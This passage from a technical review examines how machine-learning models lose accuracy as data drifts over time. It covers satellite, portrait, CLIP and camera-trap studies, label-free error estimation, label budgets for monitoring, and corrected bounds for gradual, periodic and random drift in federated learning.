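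In their results, ordinary training with a new model for each year from 1930 on gave an average accuracy of 94.7% on the current year and 91.8% on the future years in the test window, a loss of about 3 points. The much larger fall from 98% to 79.5%, the best-known figure for decay on these portraits, comes from the 1970 split, which is close to the worst cutoff available.

### How long a satellite-image model lasts

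Operators want to know how many years a model stays usable. Iovine and colleagues propose two measures and apply them to FMoW-Time. They used ten cutoffs, each with six later years to test on.

The stability horizon is the largest number of years h for which the transfer ratio g(t, t + h) is at least some threshold. For a model updated each year by further training, the horizons were 4, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 6 years, an average of 5.1.

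This figure depends heavily on the threshold, which they set at 0.6. The model's accuracy on current images averaged 32.5%, so it counted as stable until its accuracy fell to about 19.5%. Few operators would accept losing two fifths of a model's accuracy. With a threshold of 0.9, the example Iovine and colleagues give when defining the measure, the horizon would be the same or shorter. However, four of the ten values equal the maximum of six years, so those models might have lasted longer.

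The definition also bases the horizon on the last year a model meets the threshold, even if it fell below the threshold earlier. A model that fell below in its second year and rose above again in its fifth would have a horizon of at least five years. This matters for data like the portraits, where accuracy goes down and then up.

The drift horizon is meant to show when degradation becomes evident. It starts from S₀ = 0 and adds up the changes in accuracy since the training year:

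Sₕ = max(0, Sₕ₋₁ + |A(t, t + h) − A(t, t)| − ε).

Here ε is a small allowance for random variation. The horizon is the first year in which S exceeds a limit of 0.15. For the same model, the horizons were 2, 7, 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7 years, averaging 6.4. Iovine and colleagues conclude that significant drift appears only after about six years.

But 7 is the code for a model whose S never exceeded the limit during the six years of testing. Only two of the ten models crossed it, one after two years and one after six, so the average mostly reflects the length of the test. If the test had lasted ten years with no further crossings, the code would have been 11 and the average 9.6.

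The same ceiling explains why all six methods have drift horizons between 6.0 and 6.7 years, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common bound on adaptation. One method lost 11.5 points of accuracy on future images and another lost 4.0, yet their horizons were 6.1 and 6.0 years. Reporting the share of models that had crossed the limit by each year would be more informative, as medical studies do when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

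Even in a longer test, the formula would count improvements and harder images as drift, because it uses the absolute change in accuracy on different images. Replacing A(t, t) with A(t + h, t + h) and counting only shortfalls would fix both problems.

For these images, the amount of training data may matter more than drift. Yao and colleagues trained on 14 years of images together and reached 54.07% on the years that followed. Iovine and colleagues trained each model on a single year and reached only 31.9% on current images. The test years and procedures differ, but the 22-point gap is several times larger than the loss from drift in either study.

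### Large pretrained image models

Newer image models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or more, usually with captions. They can often classify images without any examples from the task (zero-shot use), so their training cutoff is the date the training pictures were collected.

*TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, with similar models trained on data up to 2022. The models had to match web images from different years with their captions. On pairs from 2021 and 2022, the older models were about 8% less accurate than the newer ones, while the newer models did about as well on these years as on 2014 to 2016. The difference was even larger for captions that mention COVID-19. On standard tests built from fixed sets of photographs, the older models looked slightly more robust than the newer ones, so an operator relying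 on those tests would have missed the decay.

A trend in a pretrained model's accuracy across test years is not by itself evidence of ageing. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) asked two versions of Google's Gemma 3 whether pairs of images and titles from Reddit were true or fake. They used 10,000 pairs per year from 2012 to 2019, half of them fake. Accuracy rose substantially over those years. All the pairs are older than the models' training cutoff of August 2024, so drift after training can't explain the rise. Later pairs may have been easier, or the training data may have contained more material from later years.

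Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, provide a harder test. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected images from 546 cameras and divided each camera's record into intervals of about 30 days, or longer when pictures were few. They used BioCLIP 2, a model trained on images of more than 800,000 species, and told it which species to expect at each site. Without any local training, the model exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras but reached only 50% to 80% at another 162.

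They examined 20 cameras more closely, with accuracy averaged over species so that rare animals counted as much as common ones:

| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without local training | 75.8 |
| Adapted to all past intervals, tested on the next one | 82.2 |
| Adapted to all intervals, including the test period | 90.4 |

Jeon and colleagues trained both adapted models with methods chosen to cope with scarce and uneven data. Ordinary fine-tuning on past data did far worse than no local training. The 8.2-point gap between the adapted models is an upper limit on the damage from drift, because the last model also had more training images. Even that model had a 9.6% error rate, which more frequent updates would not remove.

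Some of the difficulty was unrelated to time. When Jeon and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on all intervals together, which largely removes the drift, the fine-tuned model still did worse than the original at 214 of the 546 cameras. They attribute this to having few pictures of most species. On average, the two most common species made up about 71% of a camera's images.

### Why years are a poor unit of distance

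The forgetting curves have years on the horizontal axis, and most discussions of model decay also use years as the scale. But the amount of change in a year varies, as the Australian electricity data showed. In the yearbook experiments by Yao and colleagues, models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on those from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. Either the later portraits were closer to the training data in the ways that matter or they were easier to classify, and we can't tell which from the number of years.

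Over the same years, data can drift by different amounts for different tasks. The older CLIP models fell about 8% behind on matching images with captions, but Garg and colleagues found a gap of only about 1% on recognising objects from ImageNet's list of classes. For motor vehicles the gap was about 4%, presumably because cars change faster than most things on the list. They found no such gap on photographs from Flickr and suggest that some sources do not drift in harmful ways. That conclusion is weak if they used their own Flickr collection, because its pictures date from 2008 to 2014 and both groups of models had training data from after those years, so neither was out of date.

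Jeon and colleagues measured how much the mix of species changed from one interval to the next by adding up the absolute changes in the species' shares, which gives twice the total variation distance. The average was 0.77 at one camera and 0.12 at another, or total variation distances of about 0.39 and 0.06. On average, the first camera had more than six times as much label shift per month as the second. A fixed schedule, such as retraining every six months, doesn't account for this difference.

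Changes in how people collect data can also look like drift over time. Thomas and colleagues examined three large collections of web text and found that their mix of topics changed most sharply in 2017. This happened because Common Crawl, the project behind all three, began to visit many more websites that year.

Decay also depends on whether the test data is newer or older than the training data. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate language model on each year of text and measured its excess loss, meaning its loss on text from another year minus the loss on that same text of a model trained on that year. The excess grew smoothly with the number of years between the two, but it was larger for old models on new text than for new models on old text. These results concern text, but the same check could be run on the time matrix for any image data set. Symmetric measures such as total variation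 and the Fréchet distance can't predict which direction is worse, because they give the same value for both.

Peng and colleagues' claim is about the distance between distributions, so a curve of accuracy against years does not test it directly. A better test would measure the distance between every pair of years, using fixed features and equal sample sizes, then plot the accuracy shortfall relative to an up-to-date model against that distance. The most useful pairs would be the same number of years apart but differ in distance. If distance matters and age does not, the shortfall among these pairs should grow with distance. The 104 years of portraits offer 5,356 pairs of an earlier and a later year, but many share training data, and years with few portraits would have to be merged first.

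## Estimating the error when new data has no labels

Every error rate in the previous sections came from comparing predictions with correct labels, but operators often have no labels for recent data. A lender may learn whether a borrower defaults only months or years after approving the loan, and nobody checks most camera-trap pictures. The inputs are available immediately, so an operator can compute their distance from the training data without waiting for labels. If error depended reliably on distance, the operator could use that distance to estimate the error.

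### Fitting accuracy to distance

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, tried this with images. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take labelled images from the same distribution as the training data, but which the model has not seen.
2. Make many altered copies of the whole set. The alterations leave the labels correct, so it is easy to calculate the model's accuracy on each copy.
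3. Compute the Fréchet distance between each copy and the training set, using the model's own features.
4. Fit a straight line to accuracy against distance.
5. Compute the distance for the new, unlabelled data and read the expected accuracy off the line.

For handwritten digits, they made 3,000 altered copies of the MNIST test images. In each copy they replaced the plain background with patches of a photograph, then applied three alterations chosen at random from six (contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness and position). They made another 1,600 sets in the same way from photographs of 12 kinds of object in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

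In both cases the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91. A value of −1 would mean that a more distant set always had lower accuracy. But this correlation was measured on the altered sets, and the real test is whether the line predicts accuracy on data that someone else collected. Deng and Zheng had five such data sets, two of digits and three of photographs. They also trained a small neural network to predict accuracy from the distance, the feature means and a summary of the feature covariances.

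| New data | True accuracy (%) | Estimate from the line (%) | Estimate from the network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| PASCAL (photographs) | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The line was wrong by about 14 points on two of the five. Of the three photograph collections, it predicted the lowest accuracy for Caltech, but the model did best there. Caltech's pictures show one prominent object against a simple background, which makes them easy to classify but also very different from the cluttered scenes in COCO, so their distance is large.

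The network did much better, with a typical error (root mean square) of 1.5 points on the digits and 3.0 on the photographs, compared with 9.9 and 8.6 for the line. It could learn from the altered sets that some kinds of distant data are easy. Still, five data sets are too few to show that it would be this accurate elsewhere. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) extends the idea by learning from many models at once, so an operator can apply the result to a model that was not among them.

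### Equal distances, unequal accuracy

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion about distance in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of the same photographs damaged in various ways, each at five levels of severity. Two of the damaged sets had almost the same Fréchet distance from the training data, 223.36 and 224.04, but the model's accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other. Maximum mean discrepancy did no better, with accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73% on sets at 87.63 and 88.35.

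Any curve fitted to distance must give both sets in a pair like these nearly the same accuracy, so it will be wrong by at least 7 points on one set in the first pair and at least 9 in the second. Xie and colleagues picked the pairs as illustrations, so the pairs show how large the error can be but not how often errors that large occur.

Both results can be true because distance is a good predictor of error within one family of changes but a poor one across families. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, the error always rises with the Fréchet distance as both classes shift upwards. A shift of 2 parallel to the boundary leaves the error at 15.9%, but a curve fitted to the upward shifts would predict 42.1%.

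Deng and Zheng made all their altered sets the same way, by replacing backgrounds and applying random mixtures of the same few alterations. The sets therefore differ mostly in how strongly they were altered. But each set in CIFAR-10-C has a single kind of damage, and a network may be far more accurate on one kind than another.

A family can be fairly broad. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) fitted the relation on some kinds of artificial damage to ImageNet photographs and tested it on other kinds. Estimates based on the Fréchet distance differed from the true accuracy by 3.9 points on average, compared with 33 points if one assumed no loss of accuracy. When relations fitted on artificial damage were used for natural changes, such as sketches and artistic renditions, the Fréchet distance gave worse estimates than the model's average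 confidence, which was off by 9.2 points and needs no fitting.

To check such a fit, an operator can leave out one whole kind of alteration, fit the line to the rest, and measure the line's error on the kind left out. Holding out a random selection of altered sets instead would make the fit look better than it is, because every kind would appear on both sides of the split.

### Shifted features without lost performance

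The distance between training data and new data can also grow without a consistent loss in performance. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, screened a public data set of about 590,000 card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, for use in retraining experiments. Between the first and second half of the data, 190 of the 428 features had shifted significantly (p < 0.001), when fewer than one would be expected to by chance. Yet a model trained on earlier transactions did not do consistently worse on later ones, and Dasari dropped the data set from the study.

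One reason is that a statistically significant shift can be tiny. Dasari used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two samples in the share of values below any given level. If each half contains 295,000 transactions, a difference of about half a percentage point is enough for p < 0.001. The model may also make little use of many of the features that shifted.

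The choice of performance measure matters too. A model that never reports fraud is wrong on only 3.5% of these transactions. If Dasari judged performance by accuracy, as in the main experiments, the model could have become much worse at catching fraud with little change in its accuracy. Monitoring the errors directly was no easier. A standard detector used its whole retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings, because the error rate fluctuated so much on such unbalanced data.

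### Estimates from the model's confidence

Most classifiers give each class a probability, and the probability of the class they choose is their confidence. If a model is well calibrated, it is right on 80% of the examples where its confidence is 80%, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. Networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data, and two common methods are designed to correct for this using labelled data from before the drift.

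**Difference in average confidence** assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does:

estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence).

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and 94% average confidence on old data, and its average confidence on new data is 86%. Confidence has fallen by 8 points, so the estimated accuracy is 82%.

**Thresholded confidence** estimates the new accuracy as the share of new examples with a confidence above a threshold, which is set so that the share of old examples above it equals the old accuracy. In the example, where the old accuracy is 90%, the threshold might be 0.7 because 90% of old examples have a confidence above that. If only 80% of the new examples do, the estimated accuracy is 80%. Setting the threshold from old data is better than picking a round number. When Deng and Zheng counted predictions with a confidence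 above 0.7 as correct, the estimates were off by 1.5 points on the photographs but 18.1 on the digits.

In the tests by Guillory and colleagues, the difference in confidence reduced the average estimation error on natural changes from 9.2 points to 5.0. But its estimate was off by 38.9 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen to make ImageNet classifiers fail.

### Estimates from disagreement between models

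A third method trains the same network twice, with different random seeds, and estimates the error as the share of new examples on which the two runs disagree. This works if the training runs are well calibrated as a group, which means, for example, that 80% of the portraits that 80% of runs would label male are male. A single run labels one of these portraits male with probability 0.8 and is then wrong 20% of the time, and labels it female with probability 0.2 and is then wrong 80% of the time. Its error is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 32%.

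If all the runs make the same mistake, they agree and the estimated error is too low. Drift can easily cause this, since every run was trained on the same outdated examples.

A more cautious version trains the second model to disagree. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, describe how this "critic" learns to match the deployed model's answers on old data while contradicting it as often as possible on new data. The result is an upper limit on the error:

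new error ≤ old error + (disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data) + an allowance for sampling.

This resembles the bound with disc(h) in the theory section, with λ set to zero on the assumption that the same labelling rule holds in both periods. It also assumes that the real labels disagree with the model no more than the critic does. Mishra and Liu improve on this by stopping the critic from disagreeing with the model on new examples that look like old ones, because the model has probably learned those correctly.

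### How far the estimates miss

Three recent benchmarks compare these methods on many kinds of change. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 18 groups of image test sets, including FMoW, the satellite collection from which FMoW-Time comes. Mishra and Liu used ten image collections and one of text. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) included Office-31, pictures of the same types of object from three sources, and ogbn-arxiv, a network of scientific papers that changes over the years. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

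| Method | Li and colleagues, all 18 groups | Li and colleagues, FMoW | Mishra and Liu, all data | Liu and colleagues, Office-31 | Liu and colleagues, scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 4.0 | 10.9 | 38.7 | 9.1 |
| Difference in confidence | 12.7 | 3.6 | 10.5 | 34.5 | 3.7 |
| Thresholded confidence | 8.5 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 41.6 | 25.3 |
| Disagreement | 14.9 | 6.0 | – | – | – |

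(Mishra and Liu's figures exclude models trained to make old and new data look alike, and they set the threshold on entropy, a related measure of certainty.)

Thresholded confidence has the lowest error in both overall averages. But on the scientific papers, the table's clearest case of drift over time, it is off by 25.3 points, while the difference in confidence is off by only 3.7. An operator can't know in advance which of these cases their own data resembles. An estimate that is typically off by 8 points is of little use alone for detecting a 5-point drop.

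These methods also mostly err by overestimating accuracy, which is the more dangerous mistake. In Mishra and Liu's tests, average confidence did so in 90% of cases, the difference in confidence in 84% and thresholded confidence in 71%. Their own limit held in 93% of cases, but the accuracy it guaranteed was on average 11.9 points from the true value. A stricter version held in 99% of cases but was 25.4 points away.

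Newer methods have somewhat reduced the average estimation error. Li and colleagues combine the deployed model's predictions with those of CLIP, and their estimates are off by an average of 6.5 points on their 18 groups. Only part of the improvement comes from CLIP's knowledge, because the error was still 8.1 points when they replaced CLIP's predictions with random answers. Liu and colleagues learn which regions of the model's raw output tend to contain mistakes. Their estimates were off by 7.8 points on Office-31 and 1.3 on the scientific papers.

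Other methods check whether the predictions are spread across the classes as expected. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compute the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of predicted probabilities, which is high when predictions are both confident and varied. Across test sets for the same model, a linear fit to this measure explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on average, compared with 89% for thresholded confidence. But the nuclear norm became unreliable when the rarest class had less than 0.4 times as many examples as the most common one, while the difference in confidence stayed closely related to accuracy.

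Optimal transport methods have a similar weakness. They estimate error from how much the model's predictions would have to change to match the class mix of the training data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most estimates from one such method were off by less than 10 points. Under label shift, though, the method can count a real change in the class mix as error. If dwellings rise from 60% to 80% of a stream of property articles, a classifier that makes no mistakes would get an estimated error of 20%.

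Rare classes also need separate treatment. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested estimates on the two rarest classes in a heart-imaging task. Estimates based on the difference in confidence were off by 14.4 points with one correction for all classes, but by only 5.1 points with a separate correction for each class. Estimates based on thresholded confidence were off by about 3 points either way.

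### Changes that unlabelled data cannot reveal

None of these methods can detect a change in the labelling rule that leaves the inputs unchanged, because they use only the inputs and fixed models. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that when only the labelling rule changes, no combination of scores that predict a model's errors from its inputs can detect the change better than chance. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms this by experiment, where every label-free measure showed exactly zero change.

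*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who cause this kind of drift on purpose by changing their methods while keeping the overall pattern of transactions the same. Monitors that track only the inputs can't detect it.

Estimates can fail even when the inputs do change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that methods of this kind commonly assume that the right label for a given input stays the same. A sensor that loses its calibration breaks this assumption, because the same reading now has a different meaning. In the example of the two Gaussian classes, the ideal classifier is perfectly calibrated on old data, with average confidence and accuracy both at 84.1%. If both classes then shift upwards by 2, more readings lie far above the threshold, and average confidence rises to 91.4%. Average confidence and the difference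 in confidence both estimate the error at 8.6%, and thresholded confidence estimates it at 8.1%, but the true error is 42.1%.

The distance between old and new inputs would have shown that the data had changed, but not how much the error had increased. Distance is therefore more useful for deciding when to check labels than for estimating the error.

### Combining a distance alarm with a few labels

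To work out how many labels the check needs, suppose a model's error was 10% on a large old test set and the operator wants to detect a rise to 15%. The operator labels n randomly chosen recent examples and concludes that the model has got worse if its error on them exceeds a cut-off.

The observed error varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true error. This is 0.300/√n if the error is still 10% and 0.357/√n if it is 15%. To limit false alarms to 5%, the cut-off must be 1.645 standard deviations above 10%. To detect a real rise 80% of the time, it must be 0.842 standard deviations below 15%. Both conditions hold at once if

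0.10 + 1.645 × 0.300/√n = 0.15 − 0.842 × 0.357/√n.

Solving for n gives

n = ((1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05)² ≈ 253.

The cut-off is about 13.1%, or 34 mistakes in 253 examples. The number of labels depends on the old error, because error rates near 50% vary more by chance:

| Old error | New error | Labels for an 80% chance of detection | Labels for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 150 | 221 |
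| 10% | 15% | 253 | 362 |
| 20% | 25% | 419 | 589 |
| 40% | 45% | 600 | 834 |

If the old error is uncertain, the check needs more labels. With equal samples from the two periods, detecting an increase from 10% to 15% takes about 540 labels from each. Smaller increases take many more labels to detect, and an increase of 2.5 points from a known 10% takes about 950.

Repeating the check also raises the risk of false alarms. With a 5% risk each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Keeping the risk for the whole year at 5% requires a stricter cut-off and about 475 labels for each check.

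A routine based on these numbers could have two parts. The operator computes the distance often, since this takes little compute, and labels 253 random recent examples whenever it rises clearly above the baseline from old data. The operator also labels a smaller number, say 60 a month, even when there is no alarm. Only this regular labelling can detect a change in the labelling rule that leaves the inputs unchanged. Collecting 253 labels this way takes more than four months, and detection takes even longer if the pooled sample includes examples from before the change.

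The labelled examples should be a random sample of everything the model handles. Examples that get their labels through normal operation are rarely a random sample. For example, a lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Label-free estimates can still reduce the number of labels needed. The operator averages the model's estimated chance of error over all new examples, then corrects this average by the difference between actual and estimated error on the labelled ones. The correction keeps the result right on average even if the estimates are poor. If the estimated chance of error correlates at 0.5 with actual mistakes, a suitably weighted correction reduces the labels needed by about a quarter, from 253 to 190. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) develops a test that also combines labelled and unlabelled examples. In simulations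 where only the labelling rule changed, adding this method to existing tests made them clearly more likely to detect the change.

An overall error rate can hide a failure on a rare class, and detecting it requires enough labels from that class. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) makes the same point about checking for drift in each class separately. Suppose a fraud model used to miss 10% of frauds and now misses 15%. The calculation above still gives 253 labeled transactions, but all of them must be frauds. If 3.5% of transactions are fraudulent, a random sample would need about 7,200 transactions to include that many.

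## How gradual, periodic and random drift change the average error

A deployed model's average error depends on how its error rises with distance from the training data and on how far the data usually moves, which the pattern of drift determines. Peng and colleagues conclude that random drift is the most harmful of their three patterns, and in their theory it is the worst when the data changes often. Yet in their accuracy tables, every training method did best under random drift. How far the data jumps under each pattern explains much of this contradiction.

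### Averaging the error over the jumps

Let e(x) be a model's error on data at distance x from the data it last learned. If a pattern produces a jump of size x with probability P(x), the average error just after each possible change is

average error = Σ P(x) e(x).

The sum includes x = 0 because in some patterns the data sometimes stays where it is. Suppose the error is 10% at distance 0, 20% at one step and 40% at two steps. If the data moves one step every time, the average error is 20%. If it stays where it is half the time and moves two steps otherwise, the average error is 25%, although the mean distance is one step in both cases.

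This formula assumes that error depends only on the distance and that each retraining brings the model fully up to date. Real models also retain some of what they learned from older data, so error can rise less when similar data returns.

### The Markov chain

Peng and colleagues describe the changing data as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next distribution depend only on the current one. They number the distributions in the ring from 1 to D and give the three patterns these probabilities:

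- Under periodic drift, the data stays at its current distribution with probability p and otherwise moves to the next number.
- Under gradual drift, it moves to the next number with probability p and to the previous one with probability 1 − p. It never stays.
- Under random drift, it goes to each of the D distributions with probability 1/D. These probabilities add up to 1 only if the current distribution is among them.

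In the theoretical example, however, the distributions are Gaussians evenly spaced in a row, so moving from distribution D back to distribution 1 covers D − 1 steps. With five distributions, one in every five moves of "gradual" drift therefore jumps four steps.

Under gradual, periodic and random drift, each of the D distributions occurs equally often in the long run, as long as the distribution changes at all under periodic drift. A model that is never retrained would therefore have the same long-run average error under all three. The pattern affects the error only because retraining fits the model to recent data.

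The chain describes seasonal data only loosely. A real season lasts about the same time each year, but under this periodic rule the data stays at each distribution for a random number of slots. With p = 0.5, the average stay is two slots, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

### How far the data moves on average

With five distributions in a row, random drift has 25 equally likely combinations of old and new distribution. Five of them involve no movement, eight involve one step, six involve two, four involve three and two involve four. That makes 40 steps in 25 combinations, or 1.6 steps on average. For any D, the mean is

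(D² − 1) / (3D).

Under gradual drift, D − 1 of the D possible forward moves cover one step, and the other covers D − 1 steps. The same is true of backward moves, so the mean is

2(D − 1) / D.

Periodic drift makes the same forward moves, but only with probability 1 − p, so its mean is (1 − p) times this value. In the table, p = 1/D, so periodic drift stays in place as often as random drift.

| Number of distributions | Random | Gradual | Periodic, with p = 1/D |
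|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.62 |

On average, random jumps are shorter than gradual ones with four distributions, equal with five and nearly twice as long with ten. As the number of distributions, D, grows, the random mean approaches D/3, while the gradual mean never reaches 2. By this measure, random drift is at least as severe as periodic drift if both have the same D and the same chance of staying at the current distribution. Part of Peng and colleagues' claim therefore holds, but only for long rows of distributions.

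Other arrangements give different rankings. Images rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a true ring, so gradual drift always moves them one step of 90 degrees. Random drift leaves them in place a quarter of the time, moves them one step half the time and moves them two steps a quarter of the time, so its mean is also one step.

The sets of photographs in Peng and colleagues' pattern experiments differ in class mix and do not form a line or a ring. If each mix is drawn independently, sets with adjacent numbers are no more alike than any other pair. Counting any change of mix as one step, gradual drift then moves one step on average and random drift moves 1 − 1/D, where D is the number of mixes. "Gradual" drift is the harsher of the two here because it always changes the mix, while random drift sometimes keeps the same one.

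### Equal mean distance, different error

When the mean distances are equal, the shape of the error curve decides which pattern is worse. The table shows three invented curves for the four rotations, in percentage points of added error:

| Curve | Added at 0° | Added at 90° | Added at 180° | Average, always 90° | Average, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| Straight | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
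| Steepening | 0 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 15 |

On the flattening curve, a turn of 180 degrees adds little more error than a turn of 90. Random drift loses little from its longest jumps and gains a lot from the times it stays put. On the steepening curve, the long jumps are costly and small steps are better. (Mathematicians know this as Jensen's inequality.)

For rotated images, the error curve is more likely to flatten. The small vision transformers in the earlier rotation tests made most of their additional errors on digits before 45 degrees. *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation* (2023) reports an even sharper rise on the car photographs in Stanford Cars. Networks trained on upright images failed almost completely once the rotation exceeded 20 degrees, probably because cars in photographs are nearly always upright. If a quarter turn already causes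 most of the possible errors, a half turn can't add many more.

### Two mistakes in the printed bounds

Peng and colleagues rank the patterns by their upper bound on the generalization gap. With ample data, that bound depends on two mean distances, because each model trains on the current and the previous distribution. One is the mean distance between successive slots, m₁, and the other is the mean distance between slots two apart, m₂. For one client, the bound is r times the size of one step (in standard deviations) times

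[τ₁(1 − α) + τ₂α] m₁ + τ₂(1 − α) m₂.

As before, α is the weight on the newer training data, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the shares of the slot before and after the data changes.

Under random drift, m₁ and m₂ are equal, because each draw ignores the earlier ones. The expression simplifies to (1 − α + τ₂α) times the mean jump, which should be (D² − 1)/(3D). In its place, the preprint prints

5D/3 + 1/(3D) − 2.

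At D = 5 this equals 6.4, although the mean jump is 1.6 steps and the longest possible jump is four. The expression equals (D − 1)(5D − 1)/(3D), which is larger than the longest possible jump for every D > 1. The printed bound for random drift is therefore four times too high at D = 5, and this factor grows with D.

The printed formula for periodic drift is also wrong, though the one for gradual drift is correct. Periodic drift at p = 0 and gradual drift at p = 1 both always move forward, so their bounds should be equal. With D = 5 and α = τ₂ = 0.5, the printed formulas give 2.0 for periodic drift and 1.4 for gradual drift, but direct calculation gives 1.4 for both.

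The next table gives the recalculated bounds for α = τ₂ = 0.5 and p = 1/D, with the printed values in brackets.

| Number of distributions | Random | Periodic | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 (3.56) | 0.98 (1.41) | 1.06 (1.06) |
| 5 | 1.20 (4.80) | 1.15 (1.54) | 1.21 (1.21) |
| 10 | 2.48 (11.03) | 1.54 (1.78) | 1.56 (1.56) |

Under the printed formulas, random drift is the worst and gradual drift the mildest in every row. Under the recalculated bounds, the order is reversed with four distributions, so gradual drift is the worst and random drift the mildest. With ten distributions, random drift is clearly the worst, and gradual and periodic drift are almost equal.

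Peng and colleagues also state that periodic drift has a higher bound than gradual drift whenever p is below a threshold. The printed formulas put this threshold near 0.30 for D = 10 and α = τ₂ = 0.5, one of the settings they plot. The recalculated bounds have no such threshold. At p = 0, periodic drift always moves forward and gradual drift always moves backward, so their bounds are equal. Raising p makes periodic drift pause more often, while gradual drift only turns back more often. The bound for gradual drift is then at least as high as the bound for periodic drift at every p, as long as the newer data has at least half the training weight and retraining takes at most half of the slot. Both settings they plot meet these conditions.

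Setting D = 5 in the random bound is enough to check the 2026 journal version by Peng and colleagues. The factor that multiplies (1 − α + τ₂α) should then be 1.6.

### Changing p also changes the number of distributions

Peng and colleagues tested the patterns by plotting average test error against p. They report three main results:

- For the moving circles and the photographs, random drift caused more errors than periodic drift when p was below a threshold. The threshold was higher with two distributions than with five.
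- Random drift was worse than periodic drift at small p, for example below 1/D, and periodic drift was worse at larger p.
- For the photographs, they found no clear threshold below which periodic drift was worse than gradual drift, contrary to their theory.

The first two results follow largely from how they define p for random drift. The random rule contains no p, so they set p = 1/D and treat the bound as a function of p, which means that a smaller p gives more distributions. Their experiments appear to do the same, since they note that p can't go below 0.25 for digits with only four rotations. For the periodic curve, however, they keep D fixed.

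At any given p, periodic and random drift leave the data unchanged equally often, but the size of their jumps can differ. At p = 0.1, random drift chooses among ten distributions, while periodic drift may cycle through only five. If the distributions lie in a row, the mean jump is 3.3 steps for random drift and 1.44 for periodic drift. At p = 0.5, random drift chooses between only two distributions and has a mean jump of 0.5 steps, compared with 0.8 for periodic drift among five.

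The two mean jumps are equal at

p = D / (5D − 6),

where D is the fixed number of distributions for periodic drift. This is 0.26 for five distributions and 0.5 for two, so the crossing point moves in the direction that Peng and colleagues observed. The photographs do not lie in a row, but a larger number of distributions would make random drift harder there too, since more of the data would be unfamiliar. A fair test of the pattern would hold the number of distributions fixed and vary only the chance of staying.

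They attribute the third result to distances that depend on direction, as KL divergence generally does. That asymmetry may contribute, but the recalculated bounds predict no threshold between periodic and gradual drift even when distances are symmetric.

The value of p also matters under gradual drift, although the paper suggests otherwise by saying that p doesn't change the degree of drift. The data returns to the distribution before last with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or 1. A model that has just trained on that distribution should have low error when the data returns to it.

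### Accuracy with four rotations

In separate experiments, Peng and colleagues compared five training methods. They split Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 into four parts each and rotated the parts by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The distribution could switch every 100 training rounds, and each run lasted 1,200 rounds.

Plain training simply continued on the new data. AdaptiveFedAvg and FLASH raise the learning rate when they detect drift, and KLDA tries to make the features of old and new data alike. The fifth method was their own. The table shows average test accuracy in per cent:

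| Method | Clothing, periodic | Clothing, gradual | Clothing, random | CIFAR-10, periodic | CIFAR-10, gradual | CIFAR-10, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 53.02 | 53.46 | 55.25 | 66.93 | 64.61 | 71.75 |
| AdaptiveFedAvg | 49.26 | 49.40 | 53.48 | 64.91 | 65.37 | 72.79 |
| FLASH | 51.72 | 50.84 | 55.20 | 59.38 | 56.76 | 63.18 |
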